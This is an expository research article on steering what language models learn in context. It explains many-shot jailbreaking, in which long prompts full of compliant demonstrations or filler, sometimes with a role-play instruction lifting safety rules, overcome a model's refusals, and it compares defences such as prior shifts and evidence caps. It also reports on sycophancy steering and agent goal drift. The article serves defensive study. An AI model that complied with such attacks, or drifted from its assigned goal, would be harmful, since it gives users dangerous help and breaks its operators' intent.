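# Steering What a Language Model Learns from Its Prompt

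## What it means to steer learning from a prompt

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given some opening text, called the prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. Training sets the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine those probabilities, and ordinary use does not change them. But the same model can behave very differently from one prompt to the next. In-context learning is a change in a model's behaviour caused by the content of its prompt, without any change to its weights.

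A user who pastes in five invoices in the right format and asks for a sixth relies on in-context learning. So does a user who fills a prompt with examples of bad behaviour, hoping the model will continue it. Researchers who want to prevent the second use have two broad options. They can change how strongly the prompt affects the model, or they can push the model directly towards or away from some behaviour, whatever the prompt contains.

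Many researchers use the term "in-context learning" only for learning a task from worked examples in a prompt. In *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024) argue that the term should also cover instructions, role descriptions, explanations and any other context that improves a model's later predictions. This wider sense matters for AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by taking actions, because their context includes a growing record of what they have already done.

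### A model that swaps its labels

Sentiment labelling is a harmless example. A prompt lists film reviews, each labelled POS or NEG, and ends with a new review for the model to label. Each labelled review is called a demonstration, or shot. If the person writing the prompt swaps the labels, every glowing review is marked NEG. When the new review is also glowing, the model's training supports labelling it POS, but every demonstration supports NEG.

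Wei and colleagues (2023) ran this test in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, with 16 demonstrations per label on several classification tasks. They scored answers against the correct labels, so accuracy far below 50% meant that a model had followed the swapped labels. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002, one of the larger models of its day, fell from 90.3% with ordinary labels to 22.5% with swapped ones, while the accuracy of small models barely changed.

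Model size only partly determines whether a model adopts swapped labels. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, eight demonstrations with swapped labels. Its accuracy on film reviews fell from 90.4% to 47.4%, so it followed the swap about half the time. Krishna Kumar concludes that small models cannot flip their labels, but bases this on a metric that counts only answers matching both the true label and the swapped label, which is impossible when there are two labels. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) got a small Llama model to adopt rearranged labels on sentences about finance after many more demonstrations. This suggests that eight demonstrations were too few, though the comparison is loose because the datasets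 differ.

### Tokens, activations and attention

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the design these models use. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (512 in the original design). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to every vector. The vectors at any point in the stack are the model's activations. The model predicts the next token from the last token's vector after the final layer.

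Tokens affect one another through attention. Each layer has several attention heads working side by side. At a given position, a head computes a score s for that position and every earlier one, and turns the scores into weights:

weight on position i = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The weights are positive and add up to one. The head uses them to output a weighted average of vectors it derives from the tokens. Positions after the current one get no weight, so information only flows forward through the text.

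Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, traced how this machinery produces in-context learning in three models of three to four billion parameters. Their prompts used invented labels such as foo and bar, which have no prior meaning for a model to use. Around twenty heads in the middle layers copy the class of each sentence into the activation at the label that follows it. When the model reaches the new sentence, around ninety heads in the upper layers attend to the labels whose stored class matches and copy them forward. The learning in this simple task is therefore a lookup, but this account may not carry over to a long dialogue, because Gao and Gao used at most twelve demonstrations and did not study instructions or long-form tasks.

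Because attention is an average, one can separate out the demonstrations' share of it exactly. Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, write the output u of any head as

u = w·u′ + d

Here u′ is what the head would output if it did not attend to the demonstrations, w is the fraction of attention on the rest of the prompt, and d is the demonstrations' contribution. The identity applies to each head separately, and lower layers may already have carried some of the demonstrations' content into the tokens that u′ averages.

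### Prior plus evidence

Log-odds are a helpful measure of behaviour. They are the natural logarithm of the probability that a behaviour occurs divided by the probability that it doesn't, or ln(p/(1−p)). Zero means even chances, 2 means odds of about 7 to 1 in favour, and −2 means about 7 to 1 against.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, becomes a sum on this scale:

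log-odds after the demonstrations = prior + evidence

The prior, written b, is the model's log-odds for the behaviour before it has seen any demonstrations. The evidence in a demonstration is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability if the behaviour were the rule to its probability otherwise.

Suppose a model labels a glowing review NEG 2% of the time before seeing any swapped demonstrations. The odds are 1 to 49, so b = ln(1/49) ≈ −3.9. If each swapped demonstration is twice as probable under the swapped rule as under the ordinary one, it adds ln 2 ≈ 0.7 to the log-odds. After five demonstrations, the log-odds are −0.4 and the probability of the swapped answer is 40%. A sixth raises the log-odds to +0.3 and the probability to 57%. Each demonstration adds the same amount to the log-odds but not to the probability, which the first demonstration raises only from 2% to 4%.

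Treating each demonstration as adding equal evidence is an idealisation. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) found that evidence grew in proportion to the number of demonstrations, but this was in a controlled test where the exact probabilities were available. For large language models, Bigelow and colleagues use a formula in which each further demonstration counts for less than the one before. They call the resulting probability the model's "belief" in a behaviour, though the word need not mean more than that probability.

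The log-odds scale also separates a model's starting point from its movement. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) scores models by their log-odds after some evidence minus their log-odds before it, so every model starts at zero whatever its prior. A model that goes from 50% to 80% has moved by 1.4, and one that goes from 10% to 80% has moved by 3.6. Changing where a model starts is a different project from changing how far the prompt moves it.

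### Steering behaviour and changing the learning

Behaviour steering covers any method that pushes a model towards or away from a given behaviour whatever the prompt contains. Its best-known tool is the steering vector. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, built theirs from multiple-choice questions. They ran each question through the model twice, once with the answer letter that shows the behaviour and once with the letter that shows its opposite, and recorded the activation at that letter in one layer. Averaging over many questions gives

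v = mean activation on examples of the behaviour − mean activation on contrasting examples

When the model writes a reply, the method adds m·v to the activation at the same layer for every token after the prompt. The multiplier m sets how strongly the method steers, and a negative m steers away from the behaviour. One vector represented sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. When a user proposed eating only dessert at every meal, Llama 2 called this a great idea with the vector added, but brought up sugar and a balanced diet with it subtracted. Large multipliers made the text worse, which limits how strongly the method can steer.

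The same method works for refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) took the refusal direction to be the difference between a model's average activations on 32 prompts it should decline and on 32 harmless ones. Adding this direction at a single layer made the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. They used a strength of 100 for one model and 2.5 for another, so these values are hard to compare across models.

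A learning intervention changes how much, or in what way, the prompt's content alters the model's behaviour. It does not have to target a particular behaviour. For example, halving the model's attention to demonstrations weakens whatever the model learns from them, good or bad.

Between the prompt and the reply there are four places to act.

| Place | Example of a method | Effect when the prompt has no demonstrations |
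|---|---|---|
| The text that goes in | Delete or rewrite demonstrations | None |
| The weight that text gets | Lower the attention to demonstrations | None |
| The belief that results | Scale the evidence up or down | None |
| The belief that results | Shift the prior | The full shift |
| The text that comes out | Replace a flagged reply with a refusal | The same as ever |

Belief takes up two rows because a method that alters the belief can be either behaviour steering or a learning intervention. Bigelow and colleagues argue that a steering vector in effect shifts the prior, because it adds the same amount to the log-odds for every input, in proportion to the strength m. That makes it behaviour steering, even though it works deep inside the model. Scaling the evidence also alters the belief, but it is a learning intervention.

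Varying the number of demonstrations shows how steering learning differs from adding a steering vector. Steering with a refusal direction adds the same vector whether the prompt has 0 demonstrations or 500. In the label example, a steering vector that lowers the log-odds of the swapped answer by 2 reduces its probability from 2% to 0.3% with no demonstrations, and from 57% to 15% with six. A learning intervention that halves the evidence in each demonstration leaves the probability at 2% with no demonstrations and reduces it from 57% to 14% with six. The two methods would therefore look almost the same if measured only with six demonstrations.

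The attention calculation leads to the same conclusion. Suppose exp(s) in one head sums to 3 over the demonstrations and 1 over everything else, so w is 1/4. Cutting the demonstrations' total from 3 to 1 raises w to 1/2 and moves the head's output towards what it would have been without them. If the prompt has no demonstrations, w is already 1 and d is already 0, so there is no effect to reduce.

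A vector that "acts the same" under every prompt gives the same push, but the result can still vary. Panickssery and colleagues tried one vector for corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction, under different system prompts (standing instructions that come before the conversation). With no system prompt, the vector raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 57% to 83%. With a prompt in favour of corrigibility, it raised it from 79% to 93%. Both steps are about 1.3 in log-odds, as a constant shift would predict. But with a prompt against corrigibility, the probability rose only from 53% to 59%, a step of 0.2. These are averages over 50 questions, so the conversion to log-odds is rough, but the gap is large. A related weakness, described in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024), is that a fixed vector adds the same amount however much of the behaviour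 the context is already producing. The shift also stays constant only over a limited range of strengths. When Bigelow and colleagues raised the strength far enough, behaviour drifted back towards chance.

Some methods look like both kinds of steering. *In-context Vectors* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) runs a handful of demonstrations through a model, distils them into a vector, and adds that vector at every layer when the model handles a new request. This is behaviour steering by the definitions above, even though the model has in a sense learned from the demonstrations. The new prompt contains no demonstrations, and the method adds the same vector whatever the prompt contains.

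### Two problems and a standard

Many-shot jailbreaking fills a prompt with many examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests so that the model complies too. The attack gets stronger as the number of examples grows. In-context goal drift is an agent's gradual departure from its assigned goal because of what has accumulated in its context, and it can happen without an attacker. Both work through the prompt without changing the weights, so either kind of method might help. We don't yet know which kind is more robust.

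A sturdier method keeps working as the context grows. A defence that stops ten harmful demonstrations but fails at two hundred only forces the attacker to supply more of them. The method should also work on behaviours its designers never saw. A refusal vector comes from examples of refusal, and it has no obvious use against an agent that slowly trades one legitimate goal for another. Finally, the method should not interfere too much with useful learning. A model that ignored its prompt altogether would be immune to bad examples, but it also could not learn from the good ones it needs to produce the sixth invoice.

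## Why more examples overcome a model's refusals

Anil, Durmus and colleagues measured how many-shot jailbreaking grows stronger as the number of examples increases (*Many-shot Jailbreaking*, 2024). Others had already tried the attack with a handful of examples. During 2023, context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once) grew from about 4,000 tokens to as many as 10 million, which made room for hundreds of examples.

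They used three kinds of test: requests for help with misuse, such as weapons or disinformation; yes/no questions that probe for traits like psychopathy; and innocent questions, which the demonstrations paired with insulting answers. They ran most experiments on Claude 2.0, Anthropic's model at the time. Five demonstrations had no effect on it, but 256 worked consistently. On the misuse requests, the share of harmful replies was still rising when the prompts reached nearly 70,000 tokens. On the personality questions, about 128 demonstrations were enough for every model they tried, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B.

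For requests about deception, examples from a varied mix of other harmful topics worked as well as examples of deception, but examples from a single other topic failed. This looks more like the model learning to comply in general than copying an answer from the prompt.

### Intercept and slope

Counting successful attacks is a blunt measure. If the probability of a harmful answer rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, the count will probably stay at zero. Anil and colleagues therefore also tracked the negative log-likelihood, −ln P, where P is the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful answer. It is zero when the answer is certain and grows as the answer becomes less likely. Averaged over many requests, it followed a power law in the number of demonstrations N:

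−ln P = C·N^(−s) + F

C, s and F are constants fitted to the data, and F is the floor that the curve approaches as N grows. If F is zero, taking logarithms again gives a straight line:

ln(−ln P) = ln C − s·ln N

On a plot with logarithmic scales on both axes, ln C is the line's intercept and s is how steeply it falls. I.e. the intercept measures how unlikely the harmful answer is with few demonstrations, and the slope measures how fast further demonstrations change that. (Strictly, the intercept is the value at one demonstration, because zero has no logarithm, but Anil and colleagues treat it as a measure of the model's behaviour with none.)

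If C = 4, s = 0.5 and F = 0 (values invented for illustration), −ln P is 4 after one demonstration, 1 after 16 and 0.5 after 64, so P rises from 2% to 37% to 61%. Doubling C cuts P after one demonstration to 0.03%, so the model would look very safe in an ordinary test, but P still reaches 61% after 256 demonstrations. Halving s instead leaves P at 2% after one demonstration but raises the number needed to reach 61% to 4,096. If s were zero, adding demonstrations would not change P.

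### What safety training changed

Anil and colleagues measured how the intercept and slope changed over the two standard stages of safety training. In supervised fine-tuning, a model trains on examples of good replies. In reinforcement learning, it trains on scores for its own replies. Both stages raised the intercept, but neither made the slope shallower.

Training against the attack itself did no better. The researchers fine-tuned a model on harmless replies to attacks with up to ten demonstrations, then tested it on attacks with up to 30. The harmful answer became less likely with few demonstrations, but adding more still raised its probability at much the same rate as before. Reinforcement learning on similar prompts gave the same result.

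Raising the intercept has some value because each fixed increase multiplies the number of demonstrations an attacker needs. That might be enough to prevent the attack if the context window is short. But the protection is fragile, because adding a second, unrelated jailbreak made harmful replies more likely at every length tested. This fragility is the main reason to look for methods that act on the learning itself.

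One difficulty for such methods is that performance on harmless tasks, such as trivia and commonsense questions, also followed power laws, so the same mechanism may produce both kinds of learning. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family also had steeper slopes. A model's ability to use examples well may be what makes it vulnerable.

An unchanged slope can't show whether training left the evidence in each demonstration unchanged, because the power law mixes the prior with that evidence. In the invented example, two curves have the same slope, but going from one demonstration to 16 lowers −ln P by 3 when C is 4 and by 6 when C is 8. On the log-odds scale, the curve with the higher intercept moves almost twice as far.

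### A Bayesian law for the same curve

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, proposed a curve that keeps the two apart. They treat the model as uncertain about which of several tasks the prompt comes from. With two tasks, the demonstrated behaviour (+) and its alternative (−), the law has three ingredients:

- the priors ρ₊ and ρ₋, the probabilities of the two tasks before any demonstrations
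- the per-example probabilities P₊ and P₋, which are how probable a demonstration is under each task
- an efficiency coefficient K, which scales how much the model learns from each demonstration.

After N demonstrations, the odds in favour of the demonstrated task are

odds = (ρ₊/ρ₋) · (P₊/P₋)^(K·N)

The updated, or posterior, probability of that task is w = odds/(1 + odds). The model's probability for the next example is the weighted average w·P₊ + (1 − w)·P₋, which levels off at P₊ as w approaches one.

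The log odds are again the sum of a prior, ln(ρ₊/ρ₋), and evidence, K·N·ln(P₊/P₋). Every demonstration counts equally here, unlike in Bigelow and colleagues' formula. An ideal learner that updates once per example would have K = 1. Arora and colleagues let K vary because real models process text token by token and some examples are more informative than others.

Under the law, a defence that lowers the prior for compliance adds a fixed number of demonstrations to those an attacker needs, while one that lowers K multiplies the number. Suppose the prior is 1%, K is 1, and each demonstration is twice as probable under compliance as under refusal. Compliance then becomes the more likely task after seven demonstrations. Cutting the prior to 0.01% raises that number to 14, while cutting K to 0.1 with the prior still at 1% raises it to 67.

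### Toy models and a pair of real ones

To see which terms training changes, Arora and colleagues first trained small transformers on data they controlled completely. The data was an equal mix of text from five hidden Markov models, which are random sources that produce symbols by moving between unseen states. The fitted priors were roughly equal, as expected from the equal mix. K generally rose with the length of each example, also as expected, because a longer example carries more information.

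They then fine-tuned the models on only one source and tried to bring back the suppressed behaviour with demonstrations from the other four. Light fine-tuning moved the prior sharply towards the favoured source but left the models' knowledge of the others largely intact, so the demonstrations worked. With enough fine-tuning they stopped working, and larger models needed more fine-tuning to reach that point.

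The results were messier with direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of outputs and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one. It lowered the per-example probabilities for all five sources, including the favoured one, and with more training every candidate curve fitted worse. So safety training doesn't always change only the prior. It can damage a model's knowledge of an unwanted behaviour, but here it damaged the wanted behaviour as well.

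One experiment compared two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Base has had only the initial training on text, while Meta trained Instruct further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The tests included three sets of personality questions and a many-shot dataset built from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. Instruct had a lower prior for the unsafe behaviours, but with enough demonstrations the posterior saturated in both versions.

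This result agrees with the finding on Claude 2.0, and it uses a law that separates the prior from the evidence. But it covers only one pair of models, and the conclusion depends on how well the law describes them. Arora and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may involve too little training, compared with the initial training, to change more than the prior.

### Whether the models are really Bayesian

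The Bayesian law's good fit is limited evidence for it because other curves fit about as well. On seven instruction-tuned models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, its typical error was 16.3% of the average probability, compared with 16.0% for a logistic curve and 16.4% and 16.8% for two versions of the power law. The Bayesian law extrapolated better in the toy models. When fitted to the first 5% of each curve, it predicted the rest with an error of 4.9%, compared with 6.2% for the next-best curve. Arora and colleagues therefore say that their results are compatible with a Bayesian account but do not prove it.

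In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested the idea more directly. A model sees the results of 50 flips of a biased coin and then continues the list. If it is an exact Bayesian learner that treats the order of the flips as irrelevant, it learns nothing from the flips it makes up, so its predicted share of heads, averaged over many continuations, must be the same for the 51st flip as for the 100th. This is called the martingale property.

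Most of the models passed when the continuations were 25 flips long, with GPT-4 the main exception. More of them drifted at 100 flips. Every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed a test with numbers drawn from a bell curve. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed a version written in ordinary language about patients' symptoms. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

In a later reply, *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept the violations but dispute how much they matter. They agree that a model's predictions can change when the same examples are reordered, whereas an exact Bayesian learner's predictions would not. They measured how many extra bits it takes to encode the next symbol with the model's predictions instead of the exact Bayesian ones. After 256 symbols, the difference for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba,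 was 0.020 bits per symbol on coin flips, where a fair flip carries one bit, and 0.039 on a four-symbol version. Both figures come after mixing 1% of uniform guessing into the model's predictions. The predictions were also closer to the Bayesian answer than to a simple count of past frequencies, mainly when there were few examples.

The two results are compatible because a model can fail an exact test and still make nearly Bayesian predictions. We can't conclude much about refusals from either, since there is no known correct posterior for a harmful dialogue, and the demonstrations in a many-shot attack come from the attacker rather than from the model's own continuations. It seems safest to treat the prior and K as descriptions of a curve, not as quantities the model computes.

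### Long prompts with nothing harmful in them

A more serious objection is that the model may not be learning from the demonstrations at all. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) replaced the harmful demonstrations with other material and found that long prompts could still weaken refusals.

The researchers tested six instruction-tuned models from the Llama and Qwen families on 50 clearly harmful requests, with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. They ran each experiment five times, with the examples in a different order each time. They used GPT-4o to judge the replies and measured the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests a model answers under attack.

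With an ordinary instruction to be helpful, 512 harmful demonstrations raised the success rate from 0% to 92% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0% to 78% for Llama-3.1-70B. Most of the rise came between 256 demonstrations, where the rates were 10% and 4%, and 512. The other four models reached success rates between 0% and 22% at 512 demonstrations.

For the comparison of contents, Kim and colleagues switched to a role-play instruction that tells the model its safety rules no longer apply. These are the success rates with the context filled to about 128,000 tokens, next to the rate with the instruction alone:

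| Model | Instruction alone | Harmful pairs | Benign pairs | Nonsense pairs | Essays | Nonsense prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 3% | 85% | 33% | 76% | 15% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10% | 87% | 71% | 10% | 68% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36% | 14% | 4% | 12% | 16% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7% | 4% | 3% | 3% | 9% | 7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2% | 0% | 2% | 4% | 0% | 5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6% | 0% | 2% | 5% | 9% | 7% |

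Length alone could explain anything from none to all of the effect, depending on the model and the filler. For Llama-3.1-70B, nonsense prose raised the success rate more than harmful demonstrations did, so learning may explain none of the effect. For Qwen2.5-7B, harmful demonstrations raised the rate by about 76 percentage points, essays by 58, nonsense prose by 7, and nonsense pairs not at all. In the other four models, harmful demonstrations did not raise the success rate at full length.

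The benign pairs are a poor control for length because they still show an assistant answering every question. Kim and colleagues suggest that models pick up a general tendency to respond, which would be a broader kind of in-context learning. Essays and nonsense prose avoid this problem. But the role-play instruction was present throughout, so these figures show what length adds to an existing jailbreak, not whether filler would overcome refusals under an ordinary instruction.

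Another comparison varied the length of the demonstrations but not their number. For Qwen2.5-7B, 128 harmful demonstrations of about 1,000 tokens each, enough to fill the context window, gave a success rate of 92%, compared with 4% when each was about 250 tokens. A law based only on the number of demonstrations would not predict this difference. K could account for some of it, since the model may learn more from longer examples, but a sudden jump near the end of the window looks more like a model handling long inputs poorly.

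Some results support the learning account instead. With Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model whose safety filters the researchers could switch off, 512 harmful demonstrations raised the success rate from 14% to 31%. Repeating a single benign pair lowered it from 13% to 3%, and essays lowered it to below 1%. Harmful demonstrations also made Llama-3.1-8B before instruction tuning more vulnerable, while benign ones did not. I think content and length both matter, in proportions that vary a lot between models.

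The role-play results also don't look like a power law. With Llama-3.1-70B, the success rate fell from 47% after one harmful demonstration to 0% after 16, then rose to 85% after 512, whereas a power law with a positive slope can only rise. Perhaps the early demonstrations draw the model's attention away from the role-play instruction, but Kim and colleagues did not test this.

Their results also complicate the comparison of Base and Instruct. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the harmful answer kept becoming more likely with more demonstrations, but the attack success rate stayed near zero over most of the range. A particular harmful answer can become far more probable and still be less probable than a refusal. So the saturated posterior that Arora and colleagues found in this model does not mean that attacks on it succeed.

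### Measurements on newer models

In more recent measurements, jailbreak success still usually rises with the number of demonstrations, though rates differ widely between models. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, tested undefended models with 32 to 256 demonstrations. The attack success rate on Qwen2.5-7B rose steadily from 22.0% to 39.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 were more resistant, but their rates also rose, reaching 10.7% and 12.1% at 256 demonstrations. The rate on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct peaked at 63.5% with 64 demonstrations.

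That last figure is for the same model on which harmful demonstrations had little effect when Kim and colleagues used an ordinary instruction. The two groups used different requests, demonstrations and judges. Kim and colleagues had also kept only requests that several models refused outright, which makes their test harder for an attacker. An attack success rate therefore depends on the whole experimental set-up, not only the model, so rates from different papers aren't directly comparable. The exact curve is also somewhat uncertain, because Chen and colleagues list 63.5% and 39.5% again in their main results, but for 32 demonstrations.

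Chen and colleagues also recorded the two small models' final activation for a fixed harmful request and compared it with activations for ordinary harmful and harmless prompts. With one demonstration, the activation lay among those for harmful prompts, which the model refuses. As the number of demonstrations grew to 16, it moved step by step to the harmless side. This shift plausibly corresponds to the rising curve, and they interpret it as a kind of temporary fine-tuning. But all the demonstrations were harmful, so the test can't separate what the model learned from the effect of a longer prompt.

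*When Refusals Fail* (2025) added up to 200,000 tokens of padding to tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for AI agents. In preliminary runs, performance dropped markedly from about 100,000 tokens and then fell quickly towards zero. The scores give credit for partial progress and also count refusals, so a low score can mean that the agent refused the task or could no longer do it. A falling attack success rate in a very long context therefore does not necessarily show that the agent is safe.

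## Belief updates and what steering vectors change

Safety training lowers a model's prior for harmful behaviour but seems to leave its learning from harmful demonstrations mostly intact. Bigelow and colleagues hold that a steering vector only shifts the prior, and they turned that view into a formula that predicts how many demonstrations it takes to make a model adopt a behaviour. But a steering vector changes the activations while the model reads the prompt, so it might also weaken the learning itself.

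### Evidence from demonstrations

Take a behaviour c, such as answering personality questions the way a psychopath would, and call its absence c′. If x is the prompt, Bayes' rule on the log-odds scale is

ln [p(c|x) / p(c′|x)] = ln [p(c) / p(c′)] + ln [p(x|c) / p(x|c′)]

The first term on the right is the prior, b, and the second is the evidence. To work out the evidence, Bigelow and colleagues assume that a hypothesis's log-likelihood falls by a fixed amount with each demonstration that contradicts it. When all N demonstrations show the behaviour, they all contradict c′ and none contradicts c, so the evidence for c grows in proportion to N, as in the Bayesian scaling law.

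Real models respond less and less to each further demonstration, so the next step discounts the evidence. It borrows the power law from many-shot jailbreaking, under which the model's −ln P on the nth demonstration exceeds its floor by A/n^α. Adding this up over N demonstrations, and treating the sum as an integral, gives

Σ A/n^α ≈ A/(1−α) · N^(1−α)

For an ideal learner the corresponding total is N. Dividing the first total by the second gives a discount of γN^(−α), where γ = A/(1−α). Multiplying the N units of evidence by this discount gives

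evidence = γN^(1−α)

The evidence rate γ sets how strongly demonstrations raise the log-odds, and the discount exponent α sets how quickly the effect of each additional demonstration shrinks. If α is 0, every demonstration counts the same. If α is 0.5, the evidence grows with the square root of the number of demonstrations, and the hundredth adds only a twentieth as much as the first. Bayes' rule does not require this discount. Bigelow and colleagues include it because their measurements show learning slowing down, so the formula is based partly on theory and partly on fitting the data.

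### A vector as a shift of the prior

The treatment of steering rests on the linear representation hypothesis. This is the idea that a model encodes each concept as a direction in the space of its activations, with the directions for different concepts close to perpendicular. If so, a simple linear formula can read the log-odds of a behaviour from an activation v:

log-odds = d·v + k

Here d is the direction for the behaviour, d·v measures how far the activation points along it, and k is a constant. Steering with strength m replaces v with v + m·d, so the log-odds become

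d·v + k + m·(d·d)

The new term does not contain v, so it is the same for every prompt and acts as a change to the prior. A real steering vector is only an estimate of d, so Bigelow and colleagues replace d·d with a factor a that they fit to data. If s stands for the shift a·m (and no longer for the slope of the power law), the full model is

log-odds = s + b + γN^(1−α)

The signs in an earlier step of the paper do not match this formula, but Bigelow and colleagues fit this version to their data.

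The crossover point N* is the number of demonstrations at which the log-odds reach zero, so that the behaviour becomes more likely than not. Setting the formula to zero gives γN^(1−α) = −(s + b), and therefore

N* = [−(s + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

This works only while s + b is negative. If steering pushes the sum above zero, the behaviour is already more likely than not before the first demonstration.

### How well the formula fits

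Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on five personas, with 1,000 yes/no questions for each. Earlier studies of many-shot jailbreaking had used three of them: psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism. The other two were moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each question asks whether a statement is something the model would say. The persona's answer is Yes on half the questions and No on the other half, so a general preference for Yes would not be mistaken for adopting the persona.

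The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct between 0 and 128 demonstrations at 29 steering strengths, and averaged the probability of the persona's answer over 100 random prompts for each combination. This produced 725 averages per persona, which they modeled with four fitted numbers (a, b, γ and α). On steering strengths held out of the fit, the predicted and actual probabilities had a correlation of r = 0.98, where 1 is perfect. For the crossover points, r was 0.97.

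The formula also did well in other tests. Across all combinations, r was 0.98 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, although the crossover points for Qwen were harder to predict (r = 0.91). Llama-3.1-70B adopted the personas after only a few demonstrations, and r was still 0.98. On the finance sentences with rearranged labels, r was 0.96. It was lowest (0.87) for traits the model already tends to show, such as an interest in science. For some of these, the probability rose more sharply or levelled off earlier than the formula allows.

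These correlations are strong evidence that steering and demonstrations add up on the log-odds scale, but weaker evidence about long prompts. Each round of testing held out a few neighbouring steering strengths but no prompt lengths, so the formula was always fitted to data from the full range of 0 to 128 demonstrations. Nobody tested whether a curve fitted to 30 demonstrations predicts behaviour at 300, which a defender would need to know. The long plateaus near 100% probability also make a high correlation easier to reach.

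### Delaying a crossover or preventing it

We can use the formula to compare different kinds of defence. Each entry in this table is the crossover point N*, and the numbers are invented. The three behaviours differ only in their priors. With no defence, γ is 1 and α is 0.5.

| Change | Strongly suppressed harmful behaviour (b = −12) | Harmful behaviour (b = −6) | Harmless task (b = −2) |
|---|---|---|---|
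| None | 144 | 36 | 4 |
| Shift the prior by −6 | 324 | 144 | 4, or 64 if the vector also affects this task |
| Halve γ | 576 | 144 | 16 |
| Raise α to 0.75 | 20,736 | 1,296 | 16 |
| Cap the total evidence at 5 | Never | Never | 4 |

For the harmful behaviour with a prior of −6, the shift and the lower rate both move the crossover from 36 to 144 demonstrations. The shift is the better defence before the crossover. With 36 demonstrations, the probability of the behaviour is 0.2% under the shift and 5% under the lower rate. After the crossover, the lower rate does slightly better, though both defences have failed by then. With 400 demonstrations, the probability is 99.97% under the shift and 98% under the lower rate.

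Halving γ multiplies the crossover point N* by 4, whatever the prior, so it also slows down the harmless task. A well-aimed shift can leave that task unaffected. A fixed shift has less effect on a behaviour that the model already suppresses strongly. It multiplies N* by 4 when b is −6 but only by 2.25 when b is −12.

Raising α looks very effective because the table holds γ fixed. In the derivation, γ equals A/(1−α), so a method that raised α without changing A would also double γ. The crossover for the behaviour with a prior of −6 would then be 81 instead of 1,296.

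A weaker rate only delays the crossover, whereas a bound on the evidence can prevent it. As long as α is below 1, γN^(1−α) grows without limit, so enough demonstrations will overcome any fixed prior. The same is true of a shift, since a lower prior is still a fixed number. A very steep discount would itself act as a bound. If α were 2, for example, the contributions A/n² would never add up to more than about 1.64·A, however long the prompt. (The formula for N* no longer applies in that case.)

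A cap is useful only at the right height. A limit of 5 does not stop a harmful behaviour with a prior of −4 from crossing over at 16 demonstrations, the same number as without a cap. A second jailbreak that raised a prior from −6 to −4 would defeat this cap. Keeping a behaviour below the crossover is also a low standard of safety. Under the cap, the log-odds of the behaviour with a prior of −6 level off at −1, a probability of 27%, so an attacker who asked several times would probably succeed. The probability of the harmless task levels off at 95%.

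Shifting the prior becomes much more useful once a cap is in place. With both the cap and the shift of −6, the harmful behaviour never rises above 0.09%. The attacker can no longer make up for the lower prior with more demonstrations, and the cap doesn't need to be so tight that it blocks the harmless task. So the two kinds of method may work better together than alone.

All of this depends on being able to change γ, α or the total evidence in a real model. Bigelow and colleagues varied only the steering strength and the number of demonstrations. They estimated γ and α but did not try to change them.

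### Where the formula breaks down

The formula covers only binary choices, and the experiments mostly measured the probability of a Yes or a No. The rearranged labels had three options, but the researchers still scored each answer as following the new labels or not. Nobody tested whether the same four numbers describe a model that writes a long harmful reply. The formula also describes averages over many prompts, so the crossover point for one prompt could be quite different.

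All the steering vectors were computed as the difference between average activations, and they worked well only in one layer or a few. In Llama-3.1-8B, that layer was always layer 12. In phi-4-mini-instruct, a small Microsoft model, steering had no clear effect. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that such models may represent beliefs non-linearly or lack a distinct concept to steer, or that the vectors may have been poor. Under any of these explanations, a defender may have no usable shift.

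Where steering works, it works only up to a certain strength. At higher strengths, the answers drifted back towards chance (50%), even with many demonstrations. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) contains a proof that helps explain why. Transformers rescale their activations to a standard size before producing an output. If the steering vector is much larger than everything else in the activation, the rescaled activation is almost entirely the vector, so the output stops depending on the prompt. This explains why demonstrations lost their effect, but not why the answers settled at 50%.

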